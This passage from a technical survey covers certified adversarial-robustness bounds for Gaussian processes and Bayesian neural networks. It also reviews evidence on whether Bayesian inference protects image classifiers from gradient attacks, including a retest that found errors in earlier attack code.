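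On threes and fives reduced to 8 by 8 pixels, the method proved that an attacker must change at least three pixels. The Gaussian process had an accuracy of over 80%. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, reached about 70% with a guarantee of only two pixels. The largest guarantees came from full-size images of zeros and ones, with 1,000 training images summarised by four inducing points:

| Length-scale | Accuracy | Pixels an attacker must change |
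|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5% | 15 |
| 10.0 | 100% | 76 |
| 21.5 | 100% | 44 |
| 46.4 | 99.0% | 58 |

Zeros and ones are among the easiest digits to tell apart, and a model with four inducing points is a very smooth function. For threes and fives with 1,000 training images, two inducing points gave a guarantee of three pixels and an accuracy of 78%. Five inducing points raised the accuracy above 90% but reduced the guarantee to two pixels. Smith and colleagues say the guarantee fell because closely spaced inducing points allow the mean to change more steeply, which makes the model less robust, and because a sum with more terms has a looser bound. The guarantees alone do not show how much each effect contributed.

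For one model that classifies zeros and ones, they compared the guarantee with an attack that changes the pixel with the steepest gradient, searches along that pixel's range, and repeats. Over 470 confidently classified test images, the attack needed as few as five changes. The guarantee was that at least three are needed, so the true minimum for that model is three, four or five.

The results on security data were weaker. For some length-scales, an attacker had to change at least two of the four measurements used to tell genuine banknotes from forged ones. On spam data with 57 features, the method could not rule out that changing a single feature would cause a confident misclassification, for either the Gaussian process or logistic regression. An attacker who only wants to push a borderline email across the decision boundary needs smaller changes than these guarantees address.

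## Bounding how far a function drawn from a Gaussian process can move

In regression, a Gaussian process decides by its posterior mean, which branch and bound can enclose as tightly as required. But the mean can be almost flat over $T$ while individual functions from the posterior rise and fall. Cardelli and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on Gaussian processes, bound the probability of such movements,

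$$\phi(\delta) = P\big(f(x^*) - f(x) > \delta \ \text{ for some } x \in T\big),$$

where $f$ is a random function from the posterior. If $f$ is the score of the correct class, $\phi(\delta)$ is the chance that an adversary who can see $f$ finds an input that lowers the score by more than $\delta$. As with $P_{\text{safe}}$, the worst input may differ from function to function.

### Why single points and grids are not enough

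At any one input, $f(x^*) - f(x)$ is Gaussian, so its mean and variance give the exact probability that it exceeds $\delta$. But $\phi(\delta)$ also depends on how the values at different inputs vary together. Cardelli and colleagues give an example with ten independent values, each of which stays below a threshold with probability 0.85. All ten stay below it with probability $0.85^{10}$, or about 0.197. If the ten values were always equal, the probability would be 0.85. A region $T$ contains infinitely many inputs whose values are correlated, and exact formulas for the maximum of these values exist for only a few Gaussian processes.

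A certificate needs an upper bound on $\phi(\delta)$. Drawing many functions, evaluating them on a grid and counting those that fall by more than $\delta$ gives only a lower bound, apart from sampling error, because the count misses functions that fall that far only between grid points.

### From differences to a formula

The difference $g(x) = f(x^*) - f(x)$ is also a Gaussian process. Let $M$ and $\xi$ be the largest values of its mean and variance on $T$. Subtracting the mean from $g$ leaves a process $\hat g$ with mean zero. If $g$ exceeds $\delta$ at some point in $T$, then $\hat g$ exceeds $\delta - M$ there.

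The next step bounds the expected supremum of $\hat g$, which is the average, over random functions, of the highest value each reaches on $T$. Take the distance between two inputs to be the standard deviation of the difference between $f$ at one and $f$ at the other. The covering number $N(z)$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $z$, in this distance, that together cover $T$. Within one ball the function has nearly the same value everywhere, so $N(z)$ counts roughly how many separate chances the function has to reach a high value. Dudley's entropy integral turns these counts into a bound:

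$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x\in T}\hat g(x)\Big] \le 12\int_0^{\sqrt{\xi}} \sqrt{\ln N(z)}\;dz.$$

The integral can stop at $\sqrt\xi$ because one ball of that radius around $x^*$ covers all of $T$, so $\ln N(z) = \ln 1 = 0$ for any larger $z$. To bound the number of balls, Cardelli and colleagues find a constant $K$ such that this distance is at most $K$ times the ordinary distance. If $T$ is a cube with $m$ coordinates and sides of length $D$, then $N(z) \le (1 + \sqrt m K D/z)^m$.

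The Borell-TIS inequality then limits how far the supremum can rise above its expected value. The chance that it does so by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-t^2/(2\xi)}$, however many points $T$ contains. Together, the steps give

$$\phi(\delta) \le e^{-\eta^2/(2\xi)}, \qquad \eta = \delta - M - 12\int_0^{\sqrt\xi}\sqrt{m\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\sqrt m K D}{z}\Big)}\,dz,$$

provided that $\eta$ is positive. If $\delta - M$ is below the expected supremum, an average function already reaches that level, and an inequality about rare deviations from the average cannot help. The bound is then vacuous, since it only says that a probability is at most 1. Dudley's integral overestimates the expected supremum, so the bound is also vacuous for many larger values of $\delta$.

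The kernel supplies the constants. The bounds on the posterior mean give $M$, and a convex quadratic program gives an upper bound on $\xi$. For $K$, the prior is enough, because conditioning on data never increases the variance of a difference. With a squared exponential kernel of variance $\sigma^2$ and length-scale $\ell$, the prior variance of $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ is

$$2\sigma^2\big(1-e^{-\|x_1-x_2\|^2/(2\ell^2)}\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\ell^2}\,\|x_1-x_2\|^2,$$

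so $K = \sigma/\ell$ works. (The paper's own value, $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, is valid only if $\ell$ is at least about 0.71.)

For a model with several outputs, Cardelli and colleagues also bound the probability that the sum of the absolute changes in the outputs exceeds $\delta$. They divide $\delta$ equally among the outputs and add the resulting bounds. With ten outputs, the threshold for each is only $\delta/10$, so the bound becomes vacuous much sooner.

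### A numerical example

The Gaussian process from the previous section has training inputs at 0 and 2, both outputs equal to 1.385, noise variance 0.25 and $\sigma = \ell = 1$. Let $x^* = 1$ and $T = [0.9, 1.1]$, so $m = 1$, $D = 0.2$ and $K = 1$. The posterior mean is almost flat here, and $M$ is about 0.00001. The variance of the difference is largest at the ends of $T$, where $\xi = 0.0034$ and $\sqrt\xi = 0.058$. Dudley's integral, including the factor of 12, is 1.06.

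For $\delta = 1.2$, $\eta$ is 0.138 and the bound is $e^{-2.79}$, or 0.06. For $\delta = 1.3$, the bound is 0.0003. For $\delta$ up to 1.06, the method gives no useful bound.

This bound is far from tight, although Cardelli and colleagues describe their bounds as tight. A drop of 1.2 is more than 20 standard deviations, and the true expected supremum is about 0.05. If that value replaced the 1.06 from Dudley's integral, Borell-TIS would limit the chance of a drop of more than 0.2 to about 0.03. The actual chance is about 0.0006, so most of the looseness comes from Dudley's integral. Counting the balls exactly would lower 1.06 only to about 0.75, because the general-purpose factor of 12 would remain.

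The problem gets worse as more inputs vary. Since $\sqrt\xi$ is at most $\sqrt m K D$, the logarithm in the formula is always at least $\ln 2$. The bound is therefore vacuous unless $\delta$ exceeds about $10\sqrt m$ times $\sqrt\xi$. If 100 pixels can change, $\delta$ must exceed about 100 standard deviations.

### Turning a grid into a guarantee

A grid can support a certificate if one also limits how fast the functions change between the grid points. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, use this idea to bound the distance between a random function and the posterior mean over a whole region. They bound the slope by applying the entropy and Borell-TIS arguments to the function's derivative.

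The same approach works for $\phi(\delta)$. In the example, their formula gives a slope limit of 33.3, and the function minus its mean stays within this limit throughout $T$ with probability at least 0.999. A grid of 1,000 points puts every input in $T$ within 0.0001 of a grid point. Within the slope limit, the function can change by at most 0.0033 between an input and its nearest grid point, so to drop by more than 0.3 anywhere, it must drop by more than 0.2967 at some grid point. The chance of this is at most 2 in ten million at each point, and so at most 0.0002 at any of them. Adding the 0.001 for functions that exceed the slope limit proves that $\phi(0.3) \le 0.0012$, although the direct formula gives no information about a drop of 0.3.

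The slope limit is also very loose, but the calculation multiplies it by the grid spacing, which can be arbitrarily small. A finer grid has more points, but the threshold $\delta$ needed for a given probability grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The proof uses only the number of points and the largest variance, so it doesn't require evaluating the model at these points.

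### A test on a regression problem

Cardelli and colleagues first tested their method on a model with two inputs, trained on 128 noisy values of a quadratic function. They compared two boxes that extended 0.1 in each direction, for values of $\delta$ up to 0.2. As expected, the bounds on $\phi(\delta)$ were consistently higher around the point (3, 3), where the posterior mean was steep and the variance high, than around the origin, where the mean was nearly flat and the variance low.

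They also estimated the probability by drawing 10,000 functions and evaluating each at 2,025 grid points. The bound was closer to this estimate at the origin than at (3, 3). The true probability should lie between the estimate and the bound, apart from sampling error.

The probabilities in the published curves may be lower than the theorem justifies, because the code may repeat a mistake in the supplement. The integral in the theorem stops at half the diameter of $T$, where the diameter is the largest distance between any two inputs in $T$. The supplement bounds this diameter by $2\xi$, but the correct expression is $2\sqrt\xi$. In the one-dimensional example, the mistake would reduce Dudley's integral from 1.06 to 0.09.

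### Digits and infinitely wide networks

The second test used Gaussian processes that correspond to neural networks of infinite width. If a network has one hidden layer and independent random weights, its output is a sum with one term per hidden unit. By the central limit theorem, its values at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as the number of units grows. Deep networks have a similar limit. For ReLU networks, the kernel starts from $k_0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, x\cdot x'/m$, where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the prior variances of the weights and biases. Each layer then updates it by

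$$k_l(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{k_{l-1}(x,x)\,k_{l-1}(x',x')}\;\big(\sin\beta + (\pi-\beta)\cos\beta\big),$$

where $\cos\beta$ is the correlation between the values at $x$ and $x'$ in the previous layer. Conditioning this Gaussian process on data gives the predictions of an infinitely wide Bayesian network without VI or HMC.

Cardelli and colleagues trained such models on MNIST digits, treating the class labels as numbers to predict, which kept the posterior Gaussian. Patanè and colleagues point out that the method doesn't apply to true Gaussian process classification, whose outputs are not Gaussian. Accuracy rose from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000. Most of the analysis used 1,000 images and the kernel for two hidden layers.

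They took three test images and used SIFT to pick up to five patches in each, 14 in total. They then bounded the chance that changing the pixels of one patch would lower the score of the correct class by more than $\delta$. When they raised the permitted change per pixel from 0.05 to 0.15, the bound nearly doubled for some patches and barely changed for others. Patches that SIFT ranked as more prominent were not consistently more or less robust. However, these comparisons are between upper bounds, and a patch may have a higher bound only because it is larger, since Dudley's integral grows with the number of pixels.

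Some defences reject inputs at which the model's variance is high. To see how well this could work, Cardelli and colleagues ran a separate experiment that did not use Dudley's integral. They changed one patch of each test image by up to 0.15 per pixel, and divided the highest variance they found by the variance at the original image. The ratio rose with the number of training images, which should make altered images easier to detect. It fell quickly as they increased the number of layers from one to ten, and then levelled off. They suggest this may explain the mixed record of such defences on deep networks, but they tested only three patches, which is little evidence.

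### From the limit to a finite network

The limit theorem gives no error for a network of, say, 500 units, so even a certified probability of 0.01 for the limit proves nothing about that network. A certificate could be transferred with a bound on the distance between the two random functions over all of $T$. Pair each network function with a function from the Gaussian process so that the pairs are as close as possible, and let $w$ be the root mean square of the largest gap on $T$. This is the 2-Wasserstein distance in the supremum norm. For any $s > 0$, the largest gap exceeds $s$ with probability at most $w^2/s^2$, so

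$$\phi_{\text{network}}(\delta) \le \phi_{\text{GP}}(\delta - 2s) + \frac{w^2}{s^2}.$$

The term $2s$ appears because the gap can affect the values at both $x^*$ and $x$. With $s = 0.05$ and $w = 0.005$, the transfer adds 0.01 to the probability.

The proven bounds on $w$ mainly cover networks with random initial weights. *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proves a bound for deep networks that shrinks in proportion to the width to the power $-1/8$, so halving it requires a network 256 times as wide. The theorem does not give the constant in front. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, prove a bound that shrinks faster, with exponent $-1/2$ and an explicit constant. Their result requires a single hidden layer and a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU. The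 constant contains the factor $(r+1)^m$, where $r$ is the degree of the polynomial. For $r = 2$ and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this factor is about $10^{374}$, which makes the bound useless for any network that could be built.

These random weights correspond to the prior, whereas a certificate concerns the posterior. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound the distance at any time during training by gradient descent, but a network trained this way from random initial weights is not generally a draw from a Bayesian posterior. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) allows a broader range of weight distributions, but compares the network with its limit only at a finite set of inputs.

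*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) approximates a network with a trained posterior, including one from VI, by a weighted mixture of Gaussian processes. It uses a mixture because a single Gaussian process may not be close enough. For instance, no single Gaussian can match an output distribution with two peaks.

The algorithm works through the network layer by layer. With Gaussian weights, the first layer turns a fixed input into a Gaussian signal. The algorithm replaces this distribution with a finite list of points, each weighted by the probability of the region closest to it, and applies the activation function to every point. The random weights of the next layer turn each point into a Gaussian, which produces a Gaussian mixture. The algorithm then merges components to limit their number and repeats the process.

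Each replacement adds a distance that the algorithm can bound. For a standard normal distribution and 100 evenly spaced points, this distance is at most 0.047. Each later layer multiplies the accumulated distance by a factor that reflects how much the layer can stretch its input. If three layers each have a factor of 5, the 0.047 becomes 5.9. Using more points and components can make the final error as small as the user wants, but the computation this takes rises with depth.

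This guarantee also holds only at a finite set of inputs. Covering $T$ would require a grid and a limit on how fast the random network can change between grid points. Adams and colleagues note that the error bound grows linearly with the number of inputs when the outputs are only weakly correlated, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can change. Methods that analyse the network itself, such as weight boxes and BNN-DP, are therefore still needed to certify a finite network over a whole region.

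## Whether Bayesian inference by itself makes a network robust

The link between wide Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes also supports a bolder claim, that averaging over a posterior protects a model from attack without any special training. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued for this claim with a theorem and experiments in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. Laurenti and two co-authors, Wicker and Patanè, also helped develop the certificates. In 2024, researchers at New York University repeated some of the experiments and got very different results.

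### Why the gradients should cancel

Many attacks follow the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the model's error fastest. Carbone and colleagues attack a Bayesian network by averaging this gradient over networks drawn from the posterior. If the average is zero, the attack has no direction to follow.

Carbone and colleagues base their argument on the shape of the data. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and the paper treats that part as a smooth surface. It also assumes unlimited data, unlimited network width, complete training, the exact posterior and a prior that favours no weights over others.

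1. Training brings the loss to zero everywhere on the surface. The loss is therefore constant along the surface, and any remaining gradient must point away from it.
2. The data do not determine what a network does off the surface. For every network with a gradient pointing one way, another network agrees with it on the surface and has the opposite gradient.
3. Both networks fit the data equally well, so the posterior treats them equally and their gradients cancel.

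The third step has a gap, because even if networks with the opposite gradient exist, the posterior may give them much more or much less probability. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), the same six researchers say that they had conjectured the cancellation in 2020, and that it requires the networks with a given gradient to have the same total probability as those with the opposite gradient.

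Applying the argument to the loss also has a problem. A smooth, nonnegative loss that equals zero at $x^*$ is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero for each network even without averaging. The argument is more informative about the network's output, which is the subject of the 2022 theorem.

### A proof for data on a flat surface

Bortolussi and colleagues prove the cancellation for Gaussian processes whose data lie on a linear subspace, which is a flat surface through the origin. Write the posterior mean as before, $\mu(x) = \sum_i t_i\,k(x, x_i)$. Suppose the kernel depends only on the inner product of its inputs, $k(x,x_i) = g(x \cdot x_i)$, and let $v$ be a direction at right angles to the surface. The slope of the mean in that direction is

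$$\sum_i t_i\, g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0,$$

because $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every training input. The same reasoning covers kernels that depend on distance. It needs no assumption about the number of training points, and the theorem extends to classification. Since wide Bayesian networks with independent Gaussian priors approach Gaussian processes, their average gradient off the surface tends to zero as well.

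For the squared exponential kernel, one can say more. Moving a distance $s$ off the surface adds $s^2$ to the squared distance from every training input, so all the kernel values shrink by the same factor:

$$\mu(x + sv) = e^{-s^2/(2\ell^2)}\,\mu(x).$$

The latent mean never changes sign as an attacker moves an input straight off the surface, so a two-class model that decides by that sign keeps its decision at any distance. In this special case, the protection holds regardless of the kind of attack. In regression, however, the prediction shrinks towards zero and has lost 39% of its value at $s = \ell$.

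Real data are rarely this simple. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so changing only those pixels moves an image off a flat surface. But as a digit tilts or its strokes thicken, the image follows a curved path through pixel space. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because for many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction, but they don't prove it.

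The theorem also concerns only the gradient's average over the posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the gradient's variance generally does not vanish, so each network drawn from the posterior may still be vulnerable. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

An experiment tested the prediction on data along a line in the plane. With 512 hidden units, the average slope off the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 for a Bayesian network using HMC, depending on the assumed noise, and 0.123 for an ordinary network. With 16 units, it was 0.056 to 0.113 for the Bayesian network and 0.434 for the ordinary one. Both kinds of network became flatter off the line as they grew wider, but the Bayesian ones were flatter at every width.

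### Uncertainty far from the data

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) makes an earlier argument based on uncertainty rather than gradients. It counts a changed input as adversarial only if the model is confident in the wrong class. Under this definition, a model can be safe by becoming unsure, even if its most likely class changes.

They give two conditions that are sufficient together. First, the model must fit its training data perfectly and give the same answer under every transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as a small shift of an image. A model that classifies a training image correctly then also classifies all its shifted copies correctly. Second, the networks in the posterior must disagree strongly everywhere except in small balls around the training points and their transformed copies.

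Take 0.9 as the threshold for confidence in a two-class problem. Inside a ball, the model is confident of the correct class, because its output is continuous and is exactly right at the centre. Outside the balls, the second condition requires the mutual information between the weights and the label to exceed 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 split. The entropy of the averaged prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so the averaged prediction must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, which means the model is not confident of either class.

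The theorem depends mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming that the model is unsure wherever it might be wrong. Continuity sets no minimum size for the balls, so a model could meet the theorem's conditions and still be unsure about almost every new input. Gal and Smith say they have not proved that a network meeting these conditions exists. They add that a Gaussian process with an unsuitable kernel may become uncertain too slowly.

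They looked for approximate examples by running HMC on artificial digits. The digits were generated in a way that made it possible to calculate how probable each image was. Disagreement among the networks rose as images became less probable. When every pixel could change by up to 0.1, an attack changed the label of 14% of images for the HMC model and 52% for an ordinary network. Random noise of the same size had the opposite pattern, changing the label of 10% of images for the HMC model and 3% for the ordinary network. The attack drew a new network for each gradient, which may have made it weaker than an attack on the averaged prediction.

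Monte Carlo dropout did not even roughly meet the second condition. Its uncertainty had "holes" far from the training data, where the model confidently classified meaningless images as digits. Combining several separately trained dropout models filled some of the holes.

### The experiments that seemed to confirm it

In 2020 Carbone and colleagues attacked Bayesian networks on 500 MNIST images, changing each pixel by up to 0.1. Under an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, the network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still classified 97.0% of the images correctly, and the one trained with variational inference classified 93.8% correctly. The average gradient shrank towards zero as they included more networks, up to 100. But the average of 100 unrelated gradients would be about ten times smaller than a single gradient anyway. Carbone and colleagues also note that an attack that uses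 only the gradient's sign can still work when the gradient is tiny.

The effect of random noise should have raised doubts. Noise of the same size as the attack reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 85.0%, a larger drop than the attack caused, and noise also did more damage in both tests on Fashion-MNIST. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective. They may be right, but an attacker could use the noise instead, so the network's accuracy on MNIST against the worst perturbations could not have been above 85.0%.

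A February 2024 revision of the later paper added ordinary networks for comparison. The table gives the percentage of test images on which each attack failed, for networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy without attack | Single gradient step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
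| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 |

The more robust networks were also less accurate, so some of HMC's advantage may come from learning a smoother function that fits the data less closely. But among more than 1,000 networks with different settings, the more accurate HMC networks tended to be more robust to a single-step attack, while the more accurate VI networks tended to be less robust.

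Bortolussi and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no access to gradients, and it was much less effective against the Bayesian networks than against ordinary ones. However, this attack estimates the slope of the loss from small changes in the model's output, so a flat average would hinder it in the same way, and it does not independently test whether harmful inputs exist.

### What the retest found

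Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind the published claims and found errors that had weakened the attacks. After they corrected the errors, accuracy under repeated-step attacks fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.2% for HMC and from 93.8% to 0.07% for VI. Their table of these results doesn't give the perturbation size, so the reported and corrected figures may not be comparable. The 2020 figures were for changes of 0.1, while Feng and colleagues use 0.3 in their own MNIST experiments.

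Two of the errors were numerical. The code applied the softmax twice, which flattens the probabilities and weakens the gradient. Many networks also produced such large scores that rounding turned the gradient into exactly zero, so the attack had no gradient to use.

The third problem was that the code averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, whereas the model's decision depends on the averaged prediction. Suppose one network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, with a slope of 0.9 in some direction, and another gives it 0.6, with a slope of $-0.6$. With the loss $-\ln p$, the two gradients are $-1$ and $1$, which cancel. But the average probability has a slope of 0.15, so moving the opposite way lowers it. In the idealised limit this difference disappears, because all the networks make the same predictions on the data surface. With finite networks, averaging the loss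 gradients can miss an attack that would succeed. The revised experiments of Bortolussi and colleagues still average the gradients of the losses, using 50 networks per image, so their figures may also overstate robustness.

Feng and colleagues then trained their own models using HMC, mean-field VI, Monte Carlo dropout and function-space VI, a newer method that compares distributions over functions instead of weights. They attacked the averaged prediction, estimating it from ten networks at each step. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly when the attack took repeated steps and could change each pixel by up to the stated amount.

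| Dataset | Change per pixel | HMC | VI | Function-space VI | Dropout | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | not tested | 5.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

Without an attack, these models were about 99% accurate on MNIST and 92% to 95% accurate on the other two datasets. The models in the first two rows were small convolutional networks, and the CIFAR-10 models were ResNet-18s, a standard deeper design. A weaker attack would have given a misleading ranking. After a single attack step on MNIST, accuracy was 41.9% for function-space VI, 37.2% for the ordinary network and 21.4% for HMC, but repeated steps brought all of them close to zero.

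Such large perturbations defeat almost any network without special training, so the table cannot rule out a modest Bayesian advantage against smaller perturbations. Feng and colleagues report that they also tried smaller ones and again found no significant difference from ordinary networks. The evidence for HMC comes only from networks with about 100,000 weights, because running it on larger networks would have required a supercomputer.

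### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

A Bayesian model could still be useful if it detected attacks. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images, rejecting the images for which each model's uncertainty was highest. They measured accuracy on the remaining images and averaged it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejected all the ordinary images first 12.5%.

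Feng and colleagues used an attack designed to produce a wrong answer with low uncertainty. On MNIST, function-space VI scored 17.5%, mean-field VI 20.3% and dropout 27.3%. All three were more confident about the attacked images than the ordinary ones. HMC scored 60.2%, better than chance, although they describe all the methods as coming close to the minimum. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC also fell below chance, to 41.3%. Even an attack designed only to reduce accuracy pushed the three approximate methods well below 50%.

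The models were no better at recognising images of the wrong kind. Given a mixture of digits and clothing, the MNIST models normally rejected the clothing first and scored about 84%. After the clothing images were attacked to reduce the models' uncertainty, HMC scored 47.2%, the other methods scored between 15% and 20%, and most of the models rejected the digits instead. These results suggest that loose bounds are not the only reason Berrada and colleagues could guarantee so little on a similar task, though their models and perturbations were different.

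In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) write that recent attacks, including two sets published in 2025, show that Bayesian methods are not guaranteed to be robust. They also think Bayesian models give an adversary more to attack, because the adversary can target the whole predictive distribution as well as the final answer.

### Why the theorem and the attacks can both be right

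Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments that seemed to confirm the theory, but not the theory in the infinite limit. A certificate must cover every input in $T$, and a zero gradient at $x^*$ describes the model only at that point.

Consider two equally likely networks and let $s$ be the distance moved off the data surface, in either direction. The networks give the true class the probabilities

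$$p_1(s) = 0.8 + 2s - 50s^2, \qquad p_2(s) = 0.8 - 2s - 50s^2$$

for $s$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. At $s = 0$ they agree and have opposite slopes, exactly like the pairs in the cancellation argument. Their average is $0.8 - 50s^2$, which has a slope of zero at that point, so an attack that follows the average gradient from there does not move. But at $s = 0.1$ the average is 0.3. In a two-class problem, the decision is then wrong.

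An attacker who starts slightly to one side finds a nonzero gradient that leads directly to this input. A certificate for $T = [-0.1, 0.1]$ is impossible because the decision changes within $T$. For $T = [-0.05, 0.05]$, the average never falls below 0.675, so a certificate could exist. The gradient at $s = 0$ is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how sharply the function curves, which the theorem does not limit.

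Small changes to many pixels also add up to a large distance. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 moves it a Euclidean distance of 2.8, and a function can curve a great deal over that distance. Wicker and colleagues, three of whom helped to prove the 2020 theorem, likewise observe that the idealised arguments do not guarantee that a particular posterior has no adversarial examples.

### What certified comparisons add

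Certificates do not depend on how well an attack works, so they avoid the errors that Feng and colleagues found. The existing comparisons, of HMC with VI on the HCAS aircraft system and of expectation propagation with the Laplace approximation, give some evidence that a better posterior is more robust. But they compare one approximate posterior with another, so they don't show whether a Bayesian model is more robust than an ordinary one, which Feng and colleagues did test.

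The theory and the more favourable experiments make it plausible that averaging over an accurate posterior removes some weaknesses, especially for wide networks and small perturbations. The evidence doesn't justify relying on such averaging for protection. Wicker and colleagues could certify their traffic-sign network only after training it for robustness.

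## Training Bayesian networks so that robustness can be certified

*Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the training method that made the traffic-sign certificates possible. The method builds the verifier into the likelihood, so that a weight vector gains posterior probability only if it gives the training labels high probability both on the original inputs and under the worst perturbation.

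### The robust likelihood

In the standard model, the likelihood of a training label $y$ is the softmax probability that the network gives to class $y$ at the training input $x$. The robust likelihood uses the lowest probability of class $y$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, and averages it over a distribution $p_\epsilon$ of perturbation sizes:

$$p(y \mid x, w) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim p_\epsilon}\Big[\min_{|x'-x| \le \epsilon} \text{softmax}_y(f^w(x'))\Big].$$

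In the main experiments, $\epsilon$ is 0 with probability $\lambda$ and a fixed size $\eta$ otherwise. The likelihood is then $\lambda$ times the clean probability plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the worst-case probability.

The exact minimum takes too long to compute, so Wicker and colleagues use a lower bound from interval bound propagation (IBP) instead. Training handles one weight vector at a time, so IBP only has to propagate the box of inputs through the network.

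Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original image, and IBP certifies that the probability stays above 0.4 under perturbation. With equal weights, the likelihood is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$. The loss, the negative logarithm of the likelihood, is then 0.431, compared with 0.105 if only the original image counted. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the value used in the main experiments, the likelihood is 0.525 and the loss is 0.644.

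Because the averaging happens inside the logarithm, the loss on one image exceeds its clean loss by at most $\ln(1/\lambda)$, or 1.39 for $\lambda = 0.25$. This keeps a single image with a very low worst-case probability from dominating training. But raising that probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 hardly changes the loss, so training does little to start improving the network on such an image. Wicker and colleagues increase $\eta$ gradually during training, which should keep the early bounds away from zero.

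The IBP bound is differentiable with respect to the weights, so it fits into the usual methods. In variational inference (VI), each step computes the clean and worst-case probabilities for a batch of images at the weight vector it has drawn, and the new loss takes the place of the standard one. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves through weight space under a potential energy, which becomes

$$U(w) = -\ln p(w) - \sum_i \ln\big(\lambda\, c_i(w) + (1-\lambda)\, b_i(w)\big),$$

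where $c_i$ is the clean probability of the $i$-th training label and $b_i$ its certified worst case. HMC then samples in proportion to $e^{-U(w)}$, which is the prior times the robust likelihood.

### A different posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of all the training points, so small differences at each point compound. Suppose two weight vectors have equal prior probability. On each of 100 training points, the first gives the label a probability of 0.9 with a worst case of 0.4, and the second gives it 0.85 with a worst case of 0.75. Under the standard posterior, the first is $(0.9/0.85)^{100}$, or about 300, times as probable as the second. If the robust likelihood averages the standard and worst-case probabilities equally, it is 0.65 per point for the first and 0.80 for the second, which makes the second about a billion times as probable as the first.

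The robust likelihood changes the posterior, so running HMC for longer only brings the samples closer to the new posterior. A different starting point or step size changes the path of a training run but not the posterior it targets, and the effect would disappear in a long enough run of HMC.

The new posterior also depends on the verifier. If a network is robust but IBP can prove only a weak worst-case guarantee for it, the likelihood penalises it as if it were fragile. Training with a tighter verifier, such as linear bound propagation (LBP), would produce a different posterior.

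In the HMC experiments, Wicker and colleagues changed the starting point as well as the target distribution. They started standard HMC from a random draw from the prior, but robust HMC from a network already trained for ten epochs by gradient descent. With only three burn-in iterations and 25 samples, this difference may have influenced the results.

### Does the new likelihood describe the data?

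Taken literally, the robust likelihood describes a process in which an adversary alters each image before it is labelled. But people labelled MNIST's digits from unaltered images. The adversary would also need to know the label in advance, since the worst perturbation depends on the label.

The robust likelihoods of all possible labels generally don't add up to 1, as probabilities should, although Wicker and colleagues defend the formula as a well-defined probability on the grounds that it averages over a random $\epsilon$. Suppose the first of two classes has a probability of 0.9 at $x$ and between 0.4 and 0.95 in the region around it. If the clean and worst-case probabilities are weighted equally, the robust likelihood of the first label is 0.65. The second label has a clean probability of 0.1 and a worst case of 0.05, so its robust likelihood is 0.075, and the total is 0.725.

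The two values sum to 0.725. The missing 0.275 is half the range over which the network's output varies in the region, and it penalizes fragile networks. Dividing both values by 0.725 would make them a proper distribution, but it would also raise the first label's probability to 0.897, almost the standard 0.9, and so remove most of the penalty.

They also point out, correctly, that the formula reduces to the standard likelihood when $\epsilon$ is always 0, and that it equals 1 on every training point only if the network has no adversarial examples around those points. These properties support using the formula as a training objective, but they do not show that it describes how the labels arose.

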